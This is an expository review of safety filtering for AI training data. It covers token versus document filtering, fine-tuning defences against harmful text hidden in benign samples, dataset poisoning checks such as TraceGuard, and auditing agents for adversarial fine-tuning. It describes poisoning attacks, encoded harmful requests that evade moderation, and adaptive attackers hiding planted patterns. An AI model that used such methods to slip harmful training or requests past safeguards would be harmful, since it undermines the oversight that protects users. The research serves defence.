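Even a filter that makes few mistakes on single passages can make many on documents. The earlier calculation for web pages cut into pieces, repeated with a false positive rate of 0.1% per passage, gives these figures for harmless documents if errors are independent:

| Passages in the document | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
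| 40 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |

Suppose a developer has a million documents, 0.1% of them harmful, splits each into 40 passages, and removes any document with a flagged passage. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, with each error independent of the others. It will remove about 39,200 harmless documents, and only 2.4% of the documents it removes will be harmful. To keep the false positive rate for documents at 1%, the rate per passage would have to be about 0.025%.

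A real filter's errors are correlated. If it misclassifies one paragraph of a chemistry textbook, it will probably misclassify others, so false alarms will cluster in fewer documents. At the extreme, if it flagged either every passage of a harmless document or none, the rate per document would be 0.1%, the same as the rate per passage. A developer can find where its filter falls between 0.1% and 3.9% by running it on a few thousand long, harmless documents. However, clustering also concentrates the losses in particular subjects.

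The amount of harmless text lost also depends on what the developer removes. Deleting only the flagged passages loses 0.1% of the harmless text in these documents, however long they are, but the text after a gap may depend on what was deleted. A developer could instead remove a document only if at least two of its passages are flagged. For a document of 40 passages, this reduces the false positive rate from 3.9% to about 0.08% if errors are independent. A document with only one harmful passage would then almost always get through, so this rule suits policies aimed at documents that are harmful throughout.

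Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on web pages split into pieces of 500 characters. They flagged a page if its highest-scoring piece exceeded 0.4, a threshold they had chosen on separate data. They report a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on TTP-Eval, compared with 0.82 and 0.55 on OpenAI's set of short texts. Roughly a third of the items in each set are harmful, so the similar precision suggests that splitting pages did not cause many extra false alarms. This evidence is weak because the two sets follow different policies. Recall was poor on both, which Mendu and colleagues attribute to Perspective covering only some of the harms in their policy.

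Developers already filter text in pieces for other purposes. *INFUSER* filters at two levels. For the second, it splits documents into chunks of 200 to 2,048 tokens, uses a language model to score how useful each chunk would be for teaching, and drops the low-scoring ones. A safety filter could also judge both the whole document and each chunk. It would need different thresholds at the two levels, because a long document gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

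### Checking the data after packing

Chunks made for the filter may still differ from the fragments in the training run. Running the filter after packing is the surest way to judge the text the model will learn from. Reflection's method would allow this, because its software writes out the complete packed dataset before training begins. A separate program then checks where the data came from, how it was mixed, how many tokens it contains and how well it was shuffled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't list a safety filter among these checks, but one could run at the same point.

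The packed data also records where each document begins and ends, so a filter could judge each fragment separately, with the same context the model will have. If the cuts move between epochs, the filter would have to run again for each epoch, at least on the long documents. A developer who found an error in the filter during training could correct the data the model had not yet seen. Reflection's software can already rebuild the rest of a dataset without changing the part already used, although Reflection describes this as a way to add valuable new data.

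A filter that reads only fragments would flag the reprinted leaflet without the context of the introduction, and it could miss harm that is clear only from several fragments together. Verdicts on the fragments and on the whole sample are therefore both useful, and human review is most worthwhile where they differ.

To fill this gap in the research, a tester could make the same comparison on a few hundred long documents, packing them both by joining and cutting and by best-fit packing, and have people label every fragment without seeing the rest of its document. The tester could then measure what filtering whole documents had missed by calculating the share of harmful fragments that came from documents the filter had kept and the share of harmless fragments lost with documents it had removed. Because the documents and the filter would be the same in both cases, any difference in these shares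 would be due to the packing method.

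## Filtering single tokens instead of whole samples

Each token has its own term in the training loss, so a developer can also filter individual tokens. In the earlier example of a 40,000-token document with 500 harmful tokens, setting the loss mask to 0 for those 500 would keep the other 39,500 in training.

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested token filtering on pretraining data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. One reason to expect it to work came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from the few words of it quoted in some of its English training documents. A filter that judges whole documents would have to delete a lot of English to remove that French.

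### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. A developer removing knowledge of biological weapons would similarly want to preserve the related science. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. Their definition mostly follows the topics of the medical exams they later used to test the models.

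They trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, because in early experiments even their largest models did badly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text. There would have been little medical knowledge to remove.

Medical text was spread thinly through this corpus. The token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents. More than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37% of documents, and a tenth or less were in the remaining 40%. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore remove about as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave medical tokens in many of the documents that passed.

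### From interpretable features to a small classifier

Labelled tokens are harder to get than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One Claude model described each feature, and another classified each description as medical or not. Rathi and Radford then discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600 medical ones.

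They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features had activations four or more standard deviations above average on it. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this step until nothing changed. This way the label covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results.

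Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing depends on the words on both sides of it. The classifier therefore combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one backwards, and uses their internal activity to calculate how likely each token is to be medical.

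The classifier, with 61 million parameters in each direction, had an F1 of 0.880 on web documents. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. Larger versions of the classifier, trained partly on medical papers, raised the score to 0.894. All these scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, some of which are wrong.

Filtering with two models of 224 million parameters each, the largest size tested, would add about 8% to the computation for training a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only about 0.15% for one with 100 billion. These estimates use the earlier approximation for the computation that filtering adds (n / 3N).

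### Masking a token or removing it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking excludes a token from the training loss but leaves it in the text as context for later tokens. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model cannot use it to predict later tokens.

Suppose a document says, "Her doctor prescribed warfarin, so she stopped eating spinach," and the classifier labels only "prescribed warfarin" as medical. Masking means the model is not trained to predict "warfarin", but it is still trained to predict "spinach" from text that includes "warfarin", so it can still learn that the two are connected. Removal leaves a gap in place of the labeled phrase, which keeps the model from learning the connection from this sentence, but the harmless words after the gap make less sense.

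One experiment compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at many thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Each model was then tested on how well it predicted medical papers and biology papers. When the two methods worsened predictions of medical papers by the same amount, token filtering consistently worsened predictions of biology papers less.

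### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford went on to train models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect of filtering as a loss of computing efficiency:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Putting the knowledge back would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much computation.

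The ranking of the methods is more certain than the 7,000-fold estimate. Training data increased in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the reported range has 61 million, so the estimate seems to rely on extending the trend for unfiltered models below that range. The figure for document filtering corresponds to about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range.

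Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Loss masking directly affects how well a model predicts medical text, so they also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on subjects further from medicine. A Claude model graded free-form answers to common health questions, and correctness fell about tenfold according to the main text and up to twentyfold according to a chart caption. One model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

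They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers to see how quickly the knowledge came back, and compared them with a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. At the largest size, restoring ordinary performance took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking and 13 times as much after token removal. The gap between masking and removal suggests that a model learns something from tokens that serve only as context.

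Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective.

### When the labels are wrong

The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is r:

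error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − (1 − a)r

With an accuracy of 0.89, flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high.

They suggest compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, since a large enough model could still learn the other subjects from the harmless text that remains. Their experiment only partly supports this. Lower thresholds removed more medical knowledge, with some loss of ability everywhere else, but they tested this only with their best classifier.

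A developer may have no suitable autoencoder for a specialised subject, so Rathi and Radford also tested less precise labels, giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens, and filtering with these classifiers still worked. When small classifiers labelled the training data for large ones, the large token classifier became more accurate than the small one, but the large document classifier did not.

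Another option is to plan for unwanted examples that nobody labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Examples labelled as that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training. In a small test with two languages, unlabelled examples of the unwanted language also mostly changed the reserved part, so setting that part to zero removed some of what the model had learned from them. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective as the share of unlabelled examples grew.

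Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general ability, their method removed more of that knowledge than filtering out whole articles did. Training took about 6% more computation.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions, as the botulism example shows, so a developer would probably want to train it to decline them. That could be difficult, because earlier research found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

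Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of each. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

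Their explanation is that the filtered model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it often uses familiar words in a hostile way. In another test, small models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text but did badly at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a developer who removed both subjects would find it hard to make a model refuse questions about one and respond differently to the other.

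### Fine-tuning with two reference models

Fine-tuning data can do harm with far less text, because a few examples may be enough to undo a model's refusals. The harmful text may also be in samples that are otherwise worth keeping. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that two guard models, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, blocked a much smaller share of harmful samples when the harmful text was mixed with harmless text.

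Their defence, dual-reference fine-tuning, keeps every sample but changes how much the model learns from each token. It compares two reference models, the original aligned chat model and a misaligned copy that An and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful answers. The two give similar probabilities to most harmless tokens, but the misaligned model gives much higher probabilities to many harmful ones. The holdout-loss method that Chen and colleagues tried on pretraining data uses a similar comparison to score whole documents.

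For each token of an answer, training minimises this quantity:

loss = −(1/β) × log σ(β(r_p − η × r_n))

where

r_p = log(q / p)

r_n = log(q / n)

η = 1 − 4 × min(p / (p + n), 0.5)

Here q is the probability that the model being trained gives the token, p is the aligned model's probability and n is the misaligned model's. All three probabilities are conditioned on the question and the answer up to that point. The ratio r_p measures how far the model being trained has moved from the aligned model on this token, and r_n does the same for the misaligned model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the two distances count. The control value η ranges from −1 for a token that looks safe to almost 1 for one that looks harmful.

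The size of each token's update, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, is:

weight = σ(β(η × r_n − r_p)) × (1 − η)

An and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the first factor almost exactly one half. The formula then simplifies to:

weight ≈ 2p / (p + n), or 1 if that is smaller

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

| Aligned model's probability (p) | Misaligned model's probability (n) | η | Weight of the update |
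|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The model being trained learns normally from a token if the aligned model assigns it at least as high a probability as the misaligned model does. If the misaligned model's probability is 50 times as high, the token's update shrinks to about 4% of its usual size. The weight on the update never becomes negative, so the method limits what the model learns from harmful tokens but does not train it to avoid them.

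With β this small, the protection comes almost entirely from η. In one test, raising β a hundredfold reduced the share of harmful answers only from 14.3% to 13.4%.

### Results, costs and the misaligned model

An and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on mixed samples, then sent them harmful requests and had a GPT-4 model judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for one of their three mixed datasets. Constrained fine-tuning is an earlier defence that uses only the aligned model and focuses on the first few tokens of each answer.

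| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Dual-reference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 |

On the ordinary task in this dataset, the dual-reference models scored between 2.5 points lower and 1.1 points higher than the models with ordinary fine-tuning.

An and colleagues emphasise that their method reduced harmful answers to 1–3% in several cases, but it did so in only two of the nine combinations of model and dataset, both with Llama-2. In the other seven, between 19.0% and 75.4% of answers were still harmful. The method always beat the alternatives they tested, but a provider could hardly release a model that answers a third of harmful requests.

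The method was designed for mixed samples, but it worked much better when every sample was plainly harmful. Harmful answers to the same test requests then fell to between 1.8% and 3.9% for the three models.

One reason may be that the two reference models' predictions differ mostly at the start of a harmful passage. An and colleagues found that η was highest on the first few tokens. Once a harmful answer is under way, even the aligned model can often predict how the sentence continues, so p rises towards n and the later tokens get nearly their full weight. But this would happen in any harmful answer, so it can't by itself explain why mixed samples were harder.

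The extra computation is small. For the Qwen model, training the misaligned copy took 62 seconds on four H200 chips, and calculating both sets of probabilities for about 8,000 samples took 52 seconds.

The misaligned model is a bigger concern. An and colleagues trained theirs on 2,500 unsafe examples. In a test on plainly harmful samples with Llama-2, using 500 made little difference, but using 250 raised the share of harmful answers from 14.3% to 19.8%. If the examples leave out a kind of harm, the two reference models may agree on it, which leaves the defence little basis for filtering it. The provider also has to create and store a model that gives harmful answers, and prevent others from accessing it.

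Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, show how badly a weak reference model can perform. Their method, TOSS, also compares a misaligned model with a second reference model, here trained on good examples of ordinary tasks. It ranks all the tokens in the dataset by the difference between the two and masks the top 10%. The researchers measured safety by how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to one fine-tuned on every token, so 50% means no improvement.

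With Llama-2, TOSS scored about 70% on a set of harmful requests when the misaligned model was trained on 1,300 harmful examples, 56% with 1,000 and 44% with 500. With 500, filtering made the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Two more rounds of training on samples that TOSS had identified as harmful raised all three scores to about 74%.

TOSS also directly compares filtering tokens with filtering whole samples. When Li, Liu and colleagues averaged the same scores over each sample and removed the worst samples, the models were less safe and less useful than with token filtering. They also tried masking the first five tokens of every answer, where fine-tuning had changed the model most. This improved safety somewhat but made the model worse at its task, because the opening of a harmless answer often matters too.

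### The context a token label needs

How well a classifier labels a token depends on how much of the surrounding text it reads. Rathi and Radford built their classifier from models that process at most 1,024 tokens. That is plenty for deciding whether "virus" is used in its medical sense, but too little to connect the reprinted propaganda leaflet in the previous section with its explanatory introduction, which came 4,000 tokens earlier.

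A label can also change in the middle of an answer. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a guard model rescored a reply as each word was added. The safety score rose during an opening refusal, dropped sharply when the reply moved on to a harmful suggestion, and rose again with a closing refusal. The paper's training method uses such scores to weight each stretch of text. The model learns normally from stretches that score as safe, and training keeps it close to its original behaviour on the others.

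Dual-reference fine-tuning weights each token using only the text before it, so if a later sentence makes an earlier one harmful, the earlier tokens' weights don't change. Rathi and Radford's classifier could in principle catch such cases because it uses the text on both sides of a token.

### Harm made of harmless words

Some text is harmful even though none of its individual words are. For example, a post might give a private person's home address in one paragraph and the times she leaves the house alone in another, which together could help a stalker. Deleting either the address or the times would remove most of the danger, so it makes little sense to single out certain tokens as the harmful ones. A classifier trained to recognise a subject would probably pass all of them, because addresses and times appear in many harmless documents.

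A filter could first classify the whole post and then select which tokens to mask. The monitor trained on FineHarm links the two levels by learning that a harmful reply must contain at least one high-scoring word. But training that monitor on this post would raise its scores for addresses or times in general. A misaligned reference model would help only if it had been trained on similar posts. For this kind of harm, removing the whole sample may be better, even if some useful text is lost.

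Rathi and Radford describe a related gap between knowledge and capability. Their classifier flags tokens about medicine, on the assumption that these make a model good at medicine. Some tokens that affect this ability may have no obvious connection with medicine, and the classifier would not flag them.

### From medicine to adversarial data

The classifier's mistakes on ordinary medical text are largely accidental, and a model learns little from a few missed words because medicine takes a lot of text to learn. Rathi and Radford did not test their classifier on adversarial text, where an attacker would cause mistakes deliberately, and their experiment with random label errors is a poor substitute for that test.

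Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful passages of 100 tokens each, and a filter catches 89% of the harmful tokens. If the misses are spread evenly, every passage loses about 89 tokens and what remains is mostly useless. But up to 110 passages could reach the model complete if the misses are concentrated in them. Per-token recall is 89% in both cases, so testers should also report how many passages get through largely intact.

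Rathi and Radford suspect that their results also apply to filtering out text that might make a model misaligned, but they have not tested this. Deception and flattery may be harder to filter than medical content because they can appear in almost any words, while medicine has its own vocabulary. Research on fine-tuning comes closer to this problem, but its results are much less impressive than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

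The advantage of filtering tokens also shrinks when the data contains no harmful text. Li, Liu and colleagues tested TOSS on a dataset of only harmless samples, including some that earlier research had found to weaken safety training. On one set of harmful requests, TOSS scored 57.6% and a method that removes whole samples scored 51.8%. On the other set, TOSS scored 55.8% and the whole-sample method scored 55.6%.

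## When the harm lies in the dataset and not in any one sample

In the stalking example, the address and the times were in the same post. If they had been in separate posts, a filter that judged each post alone would have passed both. Finer filtering can't solve this, because neither post would contain a harmful sentence or token. The danger depends on whether a model can combine information from different training samples.

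### An unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact from hints scattered across many training documents. They were concerned that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave such hints behind. Their experiment used harmless geography in place of a dangerous fact.

The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. One item gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. No item revealed which city a code stood for, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded ones, so that no item could identify a coded city by placing it close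 to a known one.

A single distance only places the city on a huge circle around Santiago. A circle around another known city usually crosses the first at two points, and a third circle identifies the right one. The researchers had also changed each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it, so three distances would give only a rough position. The model trained on 5,045 items for each coded city.

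When the researchers then asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, on average over ten training runs. It could also use that knowledge to answer other questions about the city. When asked to pick a food commonly eaten in a coded city, it gave the right option a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, and no training item mentioned food.

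A token filter that masks every mention of Paris would leave all the distances from City 50337 in place. To stop the model from learning that City 50337 is Paris, the filter would have to mask most of those distances, each of which is harmless on its own.

Reading many samples together may not be enough either. The researchers put up to 200 of the items in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, and its answers were no better than the baseline. A guard model that reads training samples in batches could therefore miss what another model will learn from them. But GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A newer model that can reason at length or run code could probably work out the city from a few dozen distances, if something prompted it to.

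The experiment made the inference easier in other ways. Every item came with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers, and the cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, and they had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

Results on other tasks varied. In one, each training item showed a single toss of a coin that landed on one side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. All the models favoured 80% when asked, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly, which was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. Models did poorly, though better than the baseline, at identifying two mathematical functions that the training data never named.

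Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant cases, because those would require much more complex reasoning. This may not hold for later models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried with both.

### From descriptions to behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a different kind of inference, from an observation to its most likely explanation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of how three invented chatbots behave. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies.

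In one experiment, the researchers put example replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, then asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none. This evidence is modest, and a filter on the deployed model could have read the example replies because they were in the prompt.

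In the other experiment, Imran and colleagues kept all the information in the training data. They took two versions of GPT-4o, one already trained on the chatbot descriptions, and fine-tuned both in seven rounds on replies with a steadily rising share of words beginning with vowels. The version trained on the descriptions used such words as often after four rounds as the other did after seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

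This result matters more for filtering than the naming test does. The descriptions and replies were both harmless, but training on the descriptions changed how strongly the replies affected the model later. A provider that checks each uploaded file separately could miss this kind of interaction between two files. The explanation is less certain than the effect. The model became more likely to call itself Axolotl over the first two rounds and then less likely, perhaps because further training made it forget the descriptions.

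### Why scores for single samples set no limit

A dataset can also change a model without any such inference, if many ordinary-looking samples push it in the same direction. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain why a filter that scores samples one at a time can't rule this out. They consider someone who plants samples in a collection of images and captions to teach a model a false association. The planted samples share a pattern, such as a recurring phrase or a link between one subject and the name of another.

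Each training sample changes the model slightly. In simplified form, their analysis gives the effect of a shared pattern as:

effect ≈ share of the corpus that carries the pattern × average push towards the unwanted behaviour

The total effect of a dataset on a model depends on whether the changes from individual samples reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose 1,000 samples each change the model by one unit. If all the changes are in the same direction, they total 1,000 units. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is about √1,000, or 32 units. A filter that scores each sample separately could give every sample the same low score in both cases, because a single sample contains no information about how common its pattern is or in which direction the others change the model.

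For a single layer of the model, the analysis also shows when two samples, i and j, reinforce each other:

gᵢ · gⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ) × (δᵢ · δⱼ)

Here g is the change that a sample makes to the layer, h is the model's internal representation of the sample, and δ is the direction in which the sample pushes the layer's output. The dot products measure how closely two quantities point in the same direction. Two samples therefore reinforce each other strongly if the model represents them similarly and they push its output in the same direction. Before training, a developer can't measure the changes to the output but can use existing models to estimate which samples are similar.

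The derivation is an approximation that treats the samples' effects as small and additive, and assumes that the effects this leaves out are too small to produce the unwanted behaviour alone. It also doesn't show that scores for single samples are useless. CLIPScore, which rates how well a caption matches its image, caught more than 93% of the planted samples in six of the 19 attacks that Li, Xiao and colleagues tested, but less than 27% in the other 13.

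### Finding patterns across a corpus

TraceGuard is a dataset-level check that looks for patterns across many samples instead of judging each alone. It uses published models to measure how similar any two images or any two captions are. For each sample, it finds the ten most similar images in the corpus and measures how closely their captions resemble the sample's own. Most photos of beaches have captions about the sea or sand, so a beach photo with a caption about tractors would stand out. It also finds similar captions and compares their images.

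The six measurements also include how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the corpus, and whether deleting a phrase would make the caption more like those of similar images. None is reliable alone, because real collections contain many odd but harmless image-caption pairs. TraceGuard therefore combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top 10%.

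The developer doesn't know how many samples someone has planted, so TraceGuard also has to choose how much to remove. It tries several cut-offs and picks the one with the highest value of:

p × (c − 2)

Here p is the share of the corpus above the cut-off, and c is the average count for those samples minus the average for the rest. Suppose the top 5% of samples have an average count of 4.0 and the rest 0.3. The value is 0.05 × (3.7 − 2), or 0.085. If extending the cut-off to 10% lowers the averages to 2.8 and 0.2, the value falls to 0.10 × (2.6 − 2), or 0.06, so TraceGuard would select the top 5%. It can then look for unusual phrases that the suspicious samples share, add other samples that contain them, and drop selected samples that don't.

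The table compares TraceGuard with two filters that judge each sample separately. The figures are averages over the 19 attacks.

| Filter | What it examines | Planted samples removed | Harmless samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | How well the caption matches the image | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | Whether image and text are consistent | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across the corpus | 98.4% | 5.4% |

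In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time when the model was trained on data that TraceGuard had filtered. Having less training data doesn't explain this. For one attack, removing the same number of samples at random left a success rate of about 89%, compared with 4% for TraceGuard.

High recall did not always stop an attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the planted samples, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than without the filter. When every planted sample was removed in a separate run, the success rate fell to 1.55%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

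### Where TraceGuard fails

The researchers also ran adaptive tests in which the attacker knew how TraceGuard works. If the theory is right, hiding the shared pattern should weaken the attack. In one test, TraceGuard's recall fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87.4% to 8.07%. In another, recall fell to 12.67%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Avoiding detection may therefore weaken the attack, but the attacker can still keep part of its effect.

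A developer can't use TraceGuard to find out whether anyone has planted samples. It removed 5–10% of the samples in harmless corpora collected from one source and 20% of those in a harmless corpus collected from several. Some removal is unavoidable because the method takes out a minimum share even if no group of samples stands out. A developer who ran it routinely would lose that much good data every time, probably without benefit in most cases.

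It may also miss small attacks. Against one attack, it failed to find the planted samples at any of the four rates tested below 5%. Vassilev estimates that someone who plants text on the web can cause failures with far less than 5% of the data.

Most of TraceGuard would need redesigning for text alone, because five of its six measurements compare images with captions. In a fine-tuning dataset, questions and answers might take the place of images and captions, but TraceGuard's tests did not cover this. The running time of the main steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples, in tests on up to about 600,000 samples. Pretraining datasets have hundreds of times as many documents.

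### Auditing the model as well as the data

Some unwanted effects may be impossible to detect from the data alone. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that none of the dataset-level defences they tested reliably stopped an unwanted preference from reaching the trained model, although audits of the model sometimes detected it.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes checking the data and the trained model together. The auditing agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates a fine-tuning job over several steps before the provider deploys the result. It has access to the training dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

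The agent can read individual lines of the dataset or request a summary of the whole set, which a smaller model writes 100 samples at a time. It can send the same prompt to both models and compare their answers. It can also test a model on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as is or adapted to something the agent has noticed in the data. It can also write and run short programs.

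Adapting the benchmark is useful because some of the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers only to requests in a form they had learned from the training data, so they looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark. In one audit, the agent worked out an encoding from three training samples and used it to send a harmful request to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model couldn't decode the request, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. A human auditor could do the same, but a provider with thousands of customers would need many auditors.

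At the end, the agent writes a report with its evidence and a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions define 0–2 as minimal risk and 9–10 as severe, systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks models that score at or above it.

### How many attacks the agent detected

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned GPT models. Eight were adversarial, made by repeating attacks from earlier research, and five were benign. The adversarial datasets are an example of harm that a filter can't find in single samples. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of them. In a dataset where 1% of the samples were adversarial, it flagged some of the benign samples but none of the adversarial ones.

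For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, giving 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of audits of adversarial models in which the agent detected the problem, at two false positive rates.

| What the agent could do | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
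| Run the standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the dataset and send prompts | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read the dataset, send prompts and adapt the benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries and programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The biggest improvement at 1% came from letting the agent adapt the benchmark to what it had read. Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. Providers that test finished models only with fixed questions, as OpenAI's fine-tuning guide appears to describe, may therefore miss this kind of harm.

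With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The summaries helped it find the dataset with 1% adversarial samples, which it usually missed when it read only a few lines. It did worst on a dataset of number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The sequences contain no harmful statement to find or piece together, and when the agent did detect the attack, it was often because of how the prompts were worded.

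The 56.2% detection rate is imprecise because it depends on allowing a 1% false positive rate, which here means one wrong verdict in 100 audits of benign models. With all the tools, raising the threshold to avoid that error would cut detection to 6.2%. Without the summaries and programs, the agent still detected 45.3% with no false positives. One error in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. These 100 were repeated audits of only five models, so the rate for other customers' models is even less certain.

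Adversarial jobs are probably rare, so false positives matter more. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were adversarial and the agent's detection and false positive rates stayed the same, the agent would flag about 18 harmless jobs for each adversarial one it caught. It would also miss 44% of the adversarial jobs. The researchers do not yet consider the agent good enough for regular use.

### The benign models it suspected

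The five benign models were trained on general instructions (Alpaca), rated answers (HelpSteer), text about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure computer code whose stated purpose was education. The agent often gave these models high scores, sometimes with reason. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were incoherent and not very helpful. The insecure code could help someone attack a computer system. Training on Alpaca can also weaken a model's refusals.

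In these cases, "benign" describes the customer's intentions better than the resulting model. A provider that wants to catch dishonest customers should count these cases as false positives, but one that wants to avoid releasing unsafe models might find the warning useful. It could give the model more safety training without accusing the customer of anything.

The protein model is a clearer mistake. The agent gave it high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A fine-tuning service with many scientific customers would want to test the agent on several specialised datasets before using it.

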